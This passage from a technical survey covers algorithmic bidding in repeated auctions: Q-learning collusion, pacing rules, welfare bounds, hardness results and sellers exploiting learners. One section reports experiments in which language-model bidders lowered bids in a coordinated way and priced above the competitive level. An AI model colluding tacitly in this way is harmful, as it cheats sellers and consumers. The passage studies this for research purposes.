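More competition also raises first-price bids, but not always to the competitive level. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that some runs with three agents ended at bids of 0.95. Low bids prevailed again when they raised the discount factor to 0.999, although the average bid was still higher than with two agents. They also added an outside bid drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two perfectly coordinated agents would then both bid 0.50, but most ended up bidding 0.60 or 0.65.

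Research on pricing algorithms also points to exploration and timing. In a pricing game, competing firms want to coordinate on high prices, just as bidders want to coordinate on low bids. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning firms that explore enough do not collude, and there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies memoryless Q-learners that do not always change their prices at the same time. If both prices are low and one firm raises its price, the other's stays low at first, so they cannot return to high prices together. When the firms never changed prices at the same time, the outcome was close to competitive. This supports the idea that low bids in auctions depend on agents returning to them at about the same time.

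The gap between auction formats is less robust than it appears in the simplest simulations. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that format had no significant effect on revenue in its simulations with Q-learning, and that the number of bidders mattered more. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used two contextual bandit algorithms, and first-price auctions earned more when bidders paced their spending to a budget.

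### Bidders who maximize their return

Low revenue in first-price auctions may come from what bidders maximize rather than how they learn. Bichler, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Low Revenue in Display Ad Auctions*, consider bidders who maximize return on investment, $(v-p)/p$, instead of the payoff $v - p$. An advertiser may give a bidding company a fixed budget and judge the company by the value it gets per dollar. Such a bidder puts more weight on a low price than a payoff maximizer does. With a value of 1, halving the price from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the payoff from 0.50 to 0.75 but triples the return, from 1 to 3.

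In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is still best. In a first-price auction with two bidders, uniform values and a reserve price of $r$, the equilibrium bid is

$$\frac{v}{1 + \ln(v/r)}.$$

With a reserve of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25 in equilibrium, half as much as a payoff-maximizer would. The seller earns an average of about 0.18 per auction, almost 50% less than the average of about 0.34 under second-price rules.

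The size of the effect depends on the reserve, because returns become very large as prices approach zero. With a reserve of 0.01, the same bidder would bid only 0.18. The effect also depends on whether advertisers maximize the average return per auction, and Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what bidders maximize. Still, a seller who sees low bids after switching to first-price auctions cannot conclude from them that the bidders are colluding.

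### Collusion or failed learning?

Economists usually explain tacit collusion, which is collusion without an agreement, by rewards and punishments. For example, two bidders might both bid 0.05 until one of them bids more, and then bid competitively forever. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, with the 19 bids above, this is an equilibrium under first-price rules if the discount factor is at least 0.49, and under second-price rules if it is at least 0.51. This small difference cannot explain why revenue is 0.24 under first-price rules and 0.95 under second-price rules. Memoryless agents also cannot follow this strategy, because they do not remember whether anyone has bid more than 0.05.

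The alternative explanation is that the agents have failed to learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes two versions of this view in research on pricing. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute high prices to agents rarely exploring, which causes their errors to become correlated. Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. The cycle above fits this view because each agent relies on an outdated estimate when it returns to a low bid.

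Users may have little reason to replace Q-learning even though it fails to learn, because both profit from the failure. Two Q-learners earn about 0.38 each per auction. If one user switches to EXP3, both agents eventually bid 0.90 or more, and each earns at most about 0.05. The user who switches may gain for a while before the other agent adapts, so the incentive to switch depends on how long that takes.

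*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a pricing game in which two designers each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner that remembers its rival's last price. Each designer has 1,000 possible settings, and the study simulated all one million combinations. When each designer picked the best reply to the other's choice, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required settings that the designers would have to choose jointly.

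That result covers average profits over 40,000 rounds, and patience might be more profitable over a longer run. It also assumes that each firm has its own designer. But competing advertisers can use the same company's bidding tool, in which case one designer chooses the settings for both.

### Learners that avoid dominated bids

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that a large class of learning algorithms does not collude in a standard pricing game. An agent is domination-avoiding if it almost never takes an action when some other action would have earned strictly more in nearly every past round. This is weaker than being mean-based, because it doesn't rule out actions that did badly only on average. Mean-based algorithms, no-swap-regret algorithms, and multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate are all domination-avoiding.

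The proof eliminates actions in stages. If one action always earns less than another, the agents learn to stop using it. Some other actions were worthwhile only against the dropped ones, so the agents then drop those too. In the pricing game, two firms sell similar products, and the firm with the lower price gets more customers but not all of them. Elimination in this game removes every price more than two price steps from the competitive equilibrium.

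Ordinary no-regret learning is not enough to prevent high prices, since Nisan and Zerah construct no-regret agents that keep prices arbitrarily high. Q-learning is not domination-avoiding either. They explain that a Q-learner with memory can learn to avoid a price cut that is profitable now but leads to a price war later. A memoryless agent cannot predict a price war, but the outdated estimates in the cycle above can also keep it making a dominated bid.

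The theorem does not carry over directly to first-price auctions, because all losing bids earn the same. Against a rival that bids 0.95, bids of 0.05 and 0.10 both earn zero, so neither is strictly worse in every case and the elimination cannot begin. Two domination-avoiding agents could not both bid 0.20 forever, since 0.25 would have earned more every time, counting a tie as half a win. But they could repeat the low-priced four-bid pattern from the previous section indefinitely. Ruling that out requires a stronger property, such as being mean-based.

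### Rules against information channels

Lawmakers worried about collusion have considered restricting what algorithms can learn from each other. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a blanket ban could also exclude algorithms that compete. They criticize laws passed in California and New York in 2025, a 2025 US Senate bill and a 2024 Department of Justice proposal, which they read as banning either pricing algorithms or all communication between them.

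Their argument starts from agents without swap regret, which do not collude under their definition. They prove that in some games such an agent's actions come to carry valuable information about its opponent, meaning that the agent earns more than it would have by always playing any single action. A simplified version of the proof uses three actions and an opponent that can create two situations.

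| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Situation 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 500 rounds of situation 1 are followed by 500 rounds of situation 2. No fixed action earns more than zero over the whole run. An agent without swap regret has to use action 1 in the first half, because it cannot know that the situation will change, and it earns 250. In the second half it can use action 1 at most 250 times, or it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It must use action 2 in the remaining rounds. Its total is therefore at least 250 − 250 + 250 = 250. The agent profits from adapting to its opponent without receiving any messages.

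The theorem shows only that such games exist. If two bidders settle on 0.95, for example, their bids carry no information about each other. Hartline and colleagues accept that their examples may not be typical, but argue that the examples still rule out a blanket ban. They suggest testing for collusion in data on how algorithms behave, exempting algorithms that pass, and looking more closely at vendors that serve several competitors. Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction simulations offer a more concrete reason for caution, since information about the rival's bid made bidding competitive.

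### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid without a fixed learning rule. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports 24 runs of 300 first-price auctions each, between two bidders based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Both bidders valued the item equally, and each was told the minimum winning bid after every auction. The prompt for each bid included the results of up to 100 past auctions and the model's own earlier notes.

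The instructions told every agent to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies. In half the runs, they also said that lower bids lead to lower payments, and in the other half, that higher bids are more likely to win.

| Point that the instructions stressed | Average profit per bidder | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | 11.5% of the value | 77% of the value |
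| Higher bids win more often | 0.6% of the value | 99% of the value |

In equilibrium, both agents would bid their full value and earn nothing. Both statements in the instructions are true, so a change of emphasis was enough to cut the seller's revenue by about a fifth. Revenue fell even though the agents knew the minimum winning bid, the information that made Q-learners compete. The loss was still much smaller than with Q-learners that lacked this information.

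*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) encouraged its bidders more directly, with instructions that suggested bidding well below the equilibrium to signal cooperation and matching a rival that did the same. Over runs of ten rounds, the bidders lowered their bids together until they were close to the best joint outcome. This shows that language models can carry out such a plan, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

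Newer models have shown the tendency without such hints, but in pricing games rather than auctions. After the GPT-4 experiment, the same researchers tested GPT-5.2 as two competing firms in February 2026. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

High prices in such games seem to depend on having few, similar competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents told to value future profits priced 22 percent above equilibrium. The gap was 36 percent with three such agents, 11 percent with four and only 3 percent with five. Language models did not sustain any coordination with Q-learners.

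## Total value, budgets and return targets

Most of the results so far depend on which algorithms the bidders use or on whether their bids settle. Even when neither is known, low regret limits how often the item can go to a bidder who values it much less than another does. The measure used is average welfare per auction, where welfare is the total of the winners' values. The price does not affect welfare directly, because a payment only moves money from the winner to the seller.

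### Bidding half one's value

In repeated first-price auctions with persistent values, let $v$ be the highest value, $p_t$ the winning bid in auction $t$, and $\bar p$ the average winning bid. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, derive a simple bound from what the highest-value bidder would have earned by always bidding $v/2$.

1. In each auction, that bid would have earned at least $v/2 - p_t$. If it won, it earned $v/2$. If it lost, the winning bid was at least $v/2$, so $v/2 - p_t$ is zero or negative.
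2. If the top bidder's average regret is $r$, its average payoff is therefore at least $v/2 - \bar p - r$.
3. The winner's value is the sum of the price, which the seller gets, and the winner's payoff. If the other bidders do not lose money on average, the average value of the winner is at least

$$\bar p + \left(\frac{v}{2} - \bar p - r\right) = \frac{v}{2} - r.$$

The price cancels out. If prices are low, the bidder who values the item most could have won it cheaply, so it must already be earning a good payoff. If prices are high, the winners must value the item enough to pay them.

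Suppose the values are 1 and 0.4 and the top bidder's average regret is 0.01. The winner's value must then average at least 0.49, so the top bidder wins at least 15 percent of the auctions. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any algorithm with that regret, even if the other bidder behaves erratically, as long as the other bidder does not lose money.

A better choice of alternative bid gives a stronger bound. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, let the top bidder draw its bid $x$ at random between 0 and $(1 - 1/e)v$, or about $0.63v$, with density $1/(v-x)$. A winning bid of $x$ earns $v - x$, which cancels the density. Against a highest competing bid of $m$, the expected payoff is

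$$\int_m^{(1-1/e)v} (v-x)\,\frac{1}{v-x}\,dx = \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)v - m$$

if $m$ is within the range, and zero if it is higher. The best fixed bid earns at least as much as this random one, so the rest of the argument goes through with 63 percent in place of half. In the example, the top bidder now has to win at least 37 percent of the auctions. For a single item and bidders who never bid above their values, Feldman and colleagues' bound of 81 percent is stronger still.

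The argument also holds when values change between auctions, if each bidder's regret is measured against the best fixed rule for turning values into bids. One such rule is to bid half the current value, which every bidder can follow without knowing whether its value is the highest. The average regrets of all the bidders then weaken the guarantee.

Some loss is unavoidable in this case, even in equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues give the example of two bidders, one with values uniform between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 2. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition and shades its bid less. With a value of 1, it bids 0.67 and beats a stronger bidder who has a value of 1.5 but bids only 0.57.

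Second-price auctions have no such guarantee if bidders may bid above their values. The weaker bidder, however little it values the item, can then win every auction and pay nothing without either bidder having any regret, as in the example near the start. In a first-price auction, a bidder that bid high enough to deter its rival would have to pay that bid every time it won.

### From equilibrium to regret

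The price of anarchy is the worst ratio between welfare at equilibrium and the best possible welfare. In *Regret minimization and the price of total anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) proposed assuming only that players have low regret, since a Nash equilibrium may be too hard to compute. They proved that in several broad classes of games, the welfare guarantee under this assumption is as good as the one for Nash equilibria. In many cases the guarantee holds even if some players behave arbitrarily.

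This is because the proof above uses equilibrium only to rule out a gain from one particular alternative bid, and that bid does not depend on what the other bidders do. According to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026), Tim Roughgarden turned this observation into a general method, called smoothness, whose bounds extend automatically to coarse correlated equilibria.

Syrgkanis and Tardos used a version of smoothness to cover many auctions held at the same time. In the best possible allocation, each item goes to a particular bidder. That bidder could have made the random bid above for the item and earned at least 63 percent of its value, minus its price. When these amounts are added up over all items, the prices cancel again, so the total value is at least 63 percent of the best possible total, minus regret.

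The proof allows a set of items to be worth less than the sum of their separate values. For example, a second ad shown to the same person may be worth less than the first. But the proof excludes items that are valuable only in combination, because a bidder could win and pay for one without getting the other.

Low regret is also harder to achieve here, because with 100 possible bids in each of ten auctions, there are $10^{20}$ combinations to compare. If the bidder's total value is the sum of its values for the individual items, it can run a separate algorithm for each auction.

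### Pacing

Budgets undermine the argument, because a bidder who always bids half its value may run out of money. Advertising platforms usually handle budgets by pacing. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, study a standard version. Let $\rho$ be the budget divided by the number of auctions, and let $\mu$ be a number that starts at zero and measures how scarce money is. In each auction, the agent does the following:

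1. Bid $v/(1+\mu)$, or whatever is left of the budget if that is less.
2. Observe the payment $z$, which is zero after a loss.
3. Add $\epsilon(z - \rho)$ to $\mu$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size. If the result is negative, set $\mu$ to zero.

The rule also caps $\mu$. Here is a short run in second-price auctions for a bidder with a value of 1 and a budget of 0.3 per auction. The step size is 1, far larger than a real agent would use.

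| Auction | $\mu$ | Bid | Highest competing bid | Payment | New $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The agent has spent 2.2, which is 0.4 more than the planned 1.8. $\mu$ is now also 0.4, because it equals the step size times the overspending so far, as long as it does not hit a limit. In this example $\mu$ never needs to exceed 2.33, because the bid is then 0.3 and the agent cannot overspend. With a million auctions and a step size of 0.001, total overspending therefore stays below about 2,300, and the agent runs out of money at most 7,800 auctions early.

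In a second-price auction, the agent wins exactly when the item's value divided by its price is above $1 + \mu$. Pacing therefore wins the items with the most value per dollar, and with the right fixed $\mu$ no other way of bidding does noticeably better. In a first-price auction, the bid also sets the price, so scaling every value by the same factor is not generally optimal.

Agents with return targets use the same idea. They typically maximize total value, subject to getting at least a set amount of value per dollar spent. They raise their bids when they are beating the target and lower them when they are falling short. They may bid more than an item is worth to them. For example, if the target is one dollar of value per dollar spent, an agent that wins an item worth $1 for $0.20 can overpay by $0.80 elsewhere and still meet the target.

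### How fast one bidder can learn with a budget

Results for first-price auctions compare the learning bidder with one who knows only the distributions of values and competing bids, because no learner could match a bidder who foresees every competing bid. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Ai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which values are uniform between 0.4 and 1 and competing bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5. A bidder with foresight would earn about 0.45 per auction, while one who knows only the distributions can earn no more than 0.26.

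With minimum-bid feedback, a budget does not worsen the $\sqrt{T}$ rate that is possible without one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets*, prove this for values and competing bids drawn from fixed distributions. Their algorithm estimates $G(b)$, the chance that a bid of $b$ wins, and makes the bid that maximizes

$$\big(v - (1+\lambda)b\big) \times G(b).$$

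Here $\lambda$ plays the role of $\mu$, and the algorithm updates it in the same way. The agent treats each dollar it spends as $1+\lambda$ dollars, so it bids as it would without a budget if its value were $v/(1+\lambda)$ instead of $v$. With a value of 1, $\lambda = 0.25$ and uniform competing bids between 0 and 1, it bids 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Two later results relax the assumption that conditions stay fixed. Wang and Jiang (2026) let the distribution of the bidder's values shift over time. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ plus a term measuring the total shift. For example, an advertiser who does not know that its best customers shop in December may spend too much in spring. If the advertiser has a forecast of how to spread its spending over the year, the forecast's error replaces the shift term.

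Ai and colleagues first obtained a rate of $T^{7/12}$ with winning-bid feedback, for a bidder who discounts future payoffs. This is about 3,200 for a million auctions. Wang, Yang and colleagues improved the rate to $\sqrt{T}$ without discounting, under mild conditions on the distribution of values.

*Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same rate when the highest competing bid is $\alpha x$ plus noise. The bidder observes $x$, which describes the ad space, but knows neither $\alpha$ nor the distribution of the noise. It sees competing bids only when it loses, so fitting a line to those bids would give a biased estimate of $\alpha$.

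They look only at very high competing bids, which the bidder always sees because it would not outbid them. The algorithm splits the auctions into those with low $x$ and those with high $x$, then looks for the $\alpha$ that makes the 99th percentile of the remaining noise equal in both halves. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 in $\alpha$ makes the two percentiles differ by about 0.05. The method requires the highest competing bid to have at least a 1 percent chance of exceeding the bidder's value by some margin for every kind of ad space. An advertiser who values certain spaces far more than anyone else does would violate this condition.

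An agent that sees only its own results can use the simple pacing rule. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the rule's regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ in a wide range of auctions, including first-price and second-price auctions, if the distribution of competing bids stays the same. They measure regret against the best fixed multiplier, which is a weaker standard in first-price auctions.

If competing bids or values can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee low regret with a budget, though some can without one. Suppose every item costs 0.2 and the budget covers half of them. Items in the first half are worth 0.6 each, and those in the second half are either all worth 1 or all worth nothing. If the later items are worth 1, the agent misses 0.4 in profit for each item it bought early. If they are worth nothing, it loses 0.4 for each early item it passed up to save money. Whatever share of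 the budget it saves, its regret is at least $0.1T$ in one of the two cases.

### Liquid welfare

When many bidders have budgets, total value is no longer a sensible goal. Suppose advertiser A values each of 1,000 items at 1 but has a budget of 100, while B values them at 0.5 and has a budget of 1,000. Giving everything to A maximizes total value, but A could never pay for it. Theorists therefore use liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's total value only up to its budget:

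$$\sum_k \min\{B_k,\; \text{total value of the items that bidder } k \text{ wins}\}.$$

Liquid welfare is the most that the bidders could and would pay for what they get. It is 100 if A gets all the items and 500 if B does. It is highest, at 550, when A gets 100 items and B gets 900.

Gaitonde and colleagues prove that if all bidders use the pacing rule above, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, minus an error of order $n\sqrt{T \log (nT)}$ for $n$ bidders with values of at most 1. For ten bidders and a million auctions, the error is about 40,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee does not require the bids to converge. The values in each auction can be correlated across bidders, but each auction's values must be a fresh draw from the same distribution.

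The argument uses the link between $\mu$ and overspending. Over any stretch of auctions in which $\mu$ rises from zero and returns to it, the agent spends an average of $\rho$ per auction, which is the most it could contribute to liquid welfare on average. In the remaining auctions, $\mu$ is zero and the agent bids its full value. If another bidder then wins an item that the best allocation would have given to the agent, that bidder pays at least the agent's value for it.

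So either the bidder's own contribution or another bidder's payment roughly covers whatever the best allocation would have gained. Total payments cannot exceed liquid welfare, because no bidder pays more than its budget or the value it receives. The best allocation is therefore worth at most about twice the liquid welfare that the agents achieve.

*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to agents with return targets as well as budgets. The guarantee holds for any auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays between the second-highest bid and its own bid.

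Nearly half the possible value can be lost, as in this example with two bidders who must each get at least one dollar of value per dollar spent. The first values item A at 1 and item B at 0.1, and the second values only item B, at 1. Suppose the items are sold in second-price auctions, and the first bidder multiplies its values by 20 while the second bids its value. The first bidder gets A for free and B for a price of 1, so it pays 1 for a total value of 1.1 and meets its target. The second would miss its target if it won B, because it would have to pay 2. The items yield a value of 1.1 instead of 2, and neither bidder can do better by changing its multiplier.

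These guarantees apply to particular pacing rules and do not follow from low regret alone. Gaitonde and colleagues show that in repeated auctions with budgets, every bidder can have low regret while liquid welfare is an arbitrarily small share of the best possible.

First-price auctions are more robust in this respect. Fikioris and Tardos (2022), in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, assume only that each bidder earns at least a share $1/\gamma$ of what the best fixed multiplier would have earned. If $\gamma = 1$, liquid welfare in first-price auctions is at least about 42 percent of the best possible, whereas in second-price auctions it can be arbitrarily low. However, the known algorithms that work against arbitrary competitors achieve only $\gamma = T/B$, where $T$ is the number of auctions, $B$ is the budget and values are at most 1. With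 a budget of 0.2 per auction, $\gamma$ is 5 and the first-price guarantee falls to about 18 percent.

### Why not everyone can have low regret

In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (October 2026), Yang, Kumar and Kroer proved that when all pacing agents are learning at once, no efficient method can guarantee each advertiser low regret in every market of repeated second-price auctions, unless the problems in a class called PPAD can be solved efficiently. Most computer scientists believe they can't. These problems, which include computing a Nash equilibrium, always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

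When the number of auctions, $T$, grows as some power of the number of bidders, $n$, the following holds for any polynomial-time pacing method and any $\varepsilon > 0$. There are markets in which at least one bidder's expected regret, or its expected violation of its budget or return target, exceeds a constant times $T/n^{\varepsilon}$. This rules out a general guarantee of order $\sqrt{T}$, or of any power of $T$ below 1, even if a platform coordinates all the multipliers centrally.

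The first step of the proof connects regret to fluctuations in $\mu$. Suppose an agent with $\mu = 0.6$ turns down an item worth 0.75 at a price of 0.50, because it yields only 1.5 per dollar. Later, when $\mu$ has fallen to 0.2, the agent buys an item worth 0.65 at the same price. Buying the first item instead of the second would have gained 0.10 for the same money, and an agent with a constant $\mu$ never makes this kind of mistake.

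For a bidder with a budget, Yang and colleagues show that regret is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2 \;+\; \mu^* \times (\text{unspent budget}) \;-\; \bar v,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu$, $\mu^*$ is the best fixed $\mu$ in hindsight, and $\bar v$ is the highest possible value of an item. The loss grows with the square of the fluctuation because a larger swing causes more bad purchases and makes each of them costlier. The factor $\sigma$ reflects how many items are close enough to the threshold for a small change in $\mu$ to matter. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ spends half its time at 0.2 and half at 0.6, the first term is 0.01 per auction, or 10,000 in a million.

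The rest of the proof turns a good learning method into a solution of a hard problem:

1. Suppose that every bidder has low regret and stays within its budget. By the formula, the multipliers barely fluctuate, and any bidder who shades its bids by much spends nearly its whole budget.
2. Fixed multipliers with these properties form an approximate pacing equilibrium, which one can extract from the record of play.
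3. Earlier research had shown that finding a pacing equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and Yang and colleagues extend this to the markets in their proof. Simulating the learning method would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem efficiently.

To make the formula apply, they mix in a small share of auctions in which two randomly chosen bidders have evenly spread values, so that some items are always near the threshold. A similar proof covers agents that maximize value under a return target.

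The theorem does not apply if the number of auctions is exponential in the number of bidders. The agents could then find an equilibrium by brute force and stick to it, but no real market lasts that long.

### Cycles among three bidders

Common pacing algorithms can fail even in tiny markets. Yang and colleagues simulated a market with three bidders and three equally common types of item, which they took from Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*. The values vary around these averages:

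| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Item B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Item C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The bidder with the higher value wins each item, and the other interested bidder sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more for item B and lowers its own bids to stay within its budget. Bidder 3 then pays less for item C and raises its bids. That makes item A more expensive for bidder 1, which lowers its bids, and the process runs in reverse.

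In the simulations, the multipliers kept cycling and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the length of the run. This happened with both budgets and return targets, and for several update rules, one of which is essentially the pacing rule above. Reducing the step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ did not help. The market is symmetric, so the bidders could all use the same fixed multiplier, but the algorithms fail to find it. The hardness theorem therefore does not explain this failure.

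More complicated markets can be harder to predict. Paes Leme and colleagues found markets whose long-run behaviour depends on the starting bids, and others that never exactly repeat a cycle. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed that agents with return targets can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing exponentially. They designed a second-price market in which the multipliers closely follow the dynamics of Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages.

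That market is elaborate, but two bidders and two items are enough to produce chaos if the agents adjust their bids in large steps. In one case the multipliers follow the logistic map, a standard chaotic system. In its best-known form, the map replaces each number $x$ with $4x(1-x)$. Sequences that start at 0.300 and 0.301 reach 0.04 and 0.62 after ten steps. A platform that measured the multipliers to three decimal places could not forecast such a market for long.

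### How the group can do well when its members do not

The impossibility result answers a question that Gaitonde and colleagues left open, and it does not contradict their guarantee. Their proof requires each agent to spend close to its budget on average or bid its full value, and the pacing rule ensures this whether or not the bids settle. Low regret requires an agent to spend its budget at the right moments, which is much harder than spending the right amount overall.

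In the three-bidder market, for example, the cycle mostly changes prices. Each bidder would have done better by buying more when its rivals were bidding low, but the items still tend to go to the bidders that value them most. Any overpayment goes to the seller, so it does not reduce liquid welfare. A guarantee of half the optimal liquid welfare also allows a few bidders to do very badly.

Gaitonde and colleagues do give individual bidders a guarantee when competitors respond, but against a different benchmark, the sequence of multipliers that would make the agent's expected spending in every auction exactly $\rho$. The agent's regret against this sequence is low if the sequence changes little over time. This guarantee may satisfy an advertiser who wants steady spending, although the sequence may be far from the most profitable way to spend the budget.

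Regret may also be lower in real markets than in the worst case. When Gaitonde and colleagues ran their pacing rule for all bidders at once in simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, regret against the best fixed multiplier grew more slowly than $T^{3/5}$. Another common method, Adam, had lower regret but also lower liquid welfare, so the algorithm that is best for each advertiser need not be best for the market. Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor how much each advertiser's multiplier fluctuates, because platforms can observe this directly and large swings are a sign of high regret.

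## Sellers who exploit learning bidders

Kumar, Schneider and Sivan point out in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) that an advertising platform often knows how its bidders' agents learn, and may even have designed them. A seller with this knowledge can shape what the agents learn by changing the auction rules over time, without making false reports.

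Braverman and colleagues study the simplest case, with one seller and one buyer. The buyer draws a new value from a fixed distribution before each auction and runs a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each possible value. For each auction, the seller decides what each possible bid will win and how much it will cost, but the price cannot exceed the bid, so bidding zero costs nothing. The same mathematics describes a group of buyers whose values stay fixed, if one of them turns up at random for each auction and the seller cannot tell them apart.

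Some real auctions have a single buyer. For example, a start-up may be the only advertiser bidding on its own name, so its bid has to beat only the search engine's reserve price. Search engines generally keep their formulas for reserve prices secret.

In a one-off sale to a rational buyer with value $v$, the seller earns the most on average by posting the price $p$ that maximizes $p \times \Pr(v \ge p)$. This maximum is Myerson's optimal revenue for one buyer. A seller who posts this price in every auction earns about as much per auction from any no-regret buyer, because the buyer learns to buy whenever its value is above the price. No seller can earn more than about the buyer's average value per auction, because a no-regret buyer does at least about as well as if it had always bid zero.

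### Free items first, high prices later

Suppose the buyer's value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The average value is 1/2. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn the seller 1/4 per auction, and no other fixed price earns more.

The seller now runs a million auctions with only two possible bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 never wins. A bid of 1 always wins, and the item is free in the first half of the auctions but costs 1 in the second half. A mean-based agent keeps bidding 1 as long as the total earnings from that bid so far are above zero. The totals below show what bidding 1 would have earned if the buyer's value had been the same in every auction.

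| Value | Total after 500,000 auctions | Change per auction after that | When the agent stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 125,000 | −3/4 | after 667,000 auctions |
| 1/2 | 250,000 | −1/2 | at the end of the run |
| 1 | 500,000 | 0 | never |

In the first 167,000 auctions of the second half, the agent pays 1 whatever its value. In the last 333,000, it pays 1 only if its value is 1/2 or 1, which happens half the time. The seller earns about 333,000 in total, a third more than the 250,000 it would earn from the best fixed price.

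The agent has no regret at any value, because it would not have done better by making either bid every time. Only someone who knows the seller's schedule would think it foolish to pay 1 for something worth 1/2. Braverman and colleagues point out that the agent cannot know whether the expensive auctions are an anomaly or the new norm.

### Taking nearly the full value

The seller can take almost everything by adding more options. Each option may charge up to 1 and goes through three phases. It first wins nothing, then wins the item for free, and finally wins it at a price of 1. The seller staggers the phases so that a new option becomes free just as the previous one becomes expensive.

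Suppose option 1 is free for the first 10,000 of a million auctions and then costs 1, while option 2 is free for the next 9,900. For a buyer who values the item at 0.25, option 1's total payoff is 2,500 when its price rises, and option 2's is zero. Option 1's total then falls by 0.75 per auction, and option 2's rises by 0.25. After 2,500 auctions both totals are 625, and the agent switches to option 2. It has paid 1 in each of those 2,500 auctions, and it gets the item free in the next 7,400.

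An agent with a value of 0.5 would pay in 5,000 auctions before switching, and one with a value of 0.9 would pay in 9,000. So the share of auctions in which the agent pays 1 roughly equals its value, and so does the average price. Option 3 then replaces option 2 in the same way, and so on, with each stage 1 percent shorter than the last. By the formulas of Braverman and colleagues, about 460 options are enough for the seller to take 98 percent of the buyer's average value, apart from an error that becomes negligible in long runs. The seller can fix the whole schedule in advance, without knowing the distribution of values or watching the bids.

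With several buyers, giving items away is riskier for the seller, who can collect the full value only if the item nearly always goes to the buyer who values it most. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) nevertheless design an auction that earns the full expected welfare, which is the average of the highest value among the buyers. The buyers must be mean-based and draw their values independently from the same distribution, but the seller does not need to know which mean-based algorithm they use.

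### When buyers never bid above their values

The method relies on buyers being willing to bid above their values. In the first example, a buyer with a value of 1/4 has to try a bid of 1 to discover that the item is free. Bidding above one's value in a first-price auction can never be profitable, so a sensible agent would not consider such bids. Aggarwal and colleagues assume that agents never bid above their values, and note that without this assumption a seller could take the full value when values are redrawn for each auction.

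The seller can still earn more than it would from the best fixed price by lowering its reserve over time. For example, with the same three values, it could use a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 for the first third of the run and 1/4 after that.

| Value | What the agent does | Contribution to revenue per auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | loses at first, then wins with 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
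| 1/2 | bids 1/2, then 1/4 | 1/4 × (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/12 |
| 1 | bids 1/2 throughout | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |

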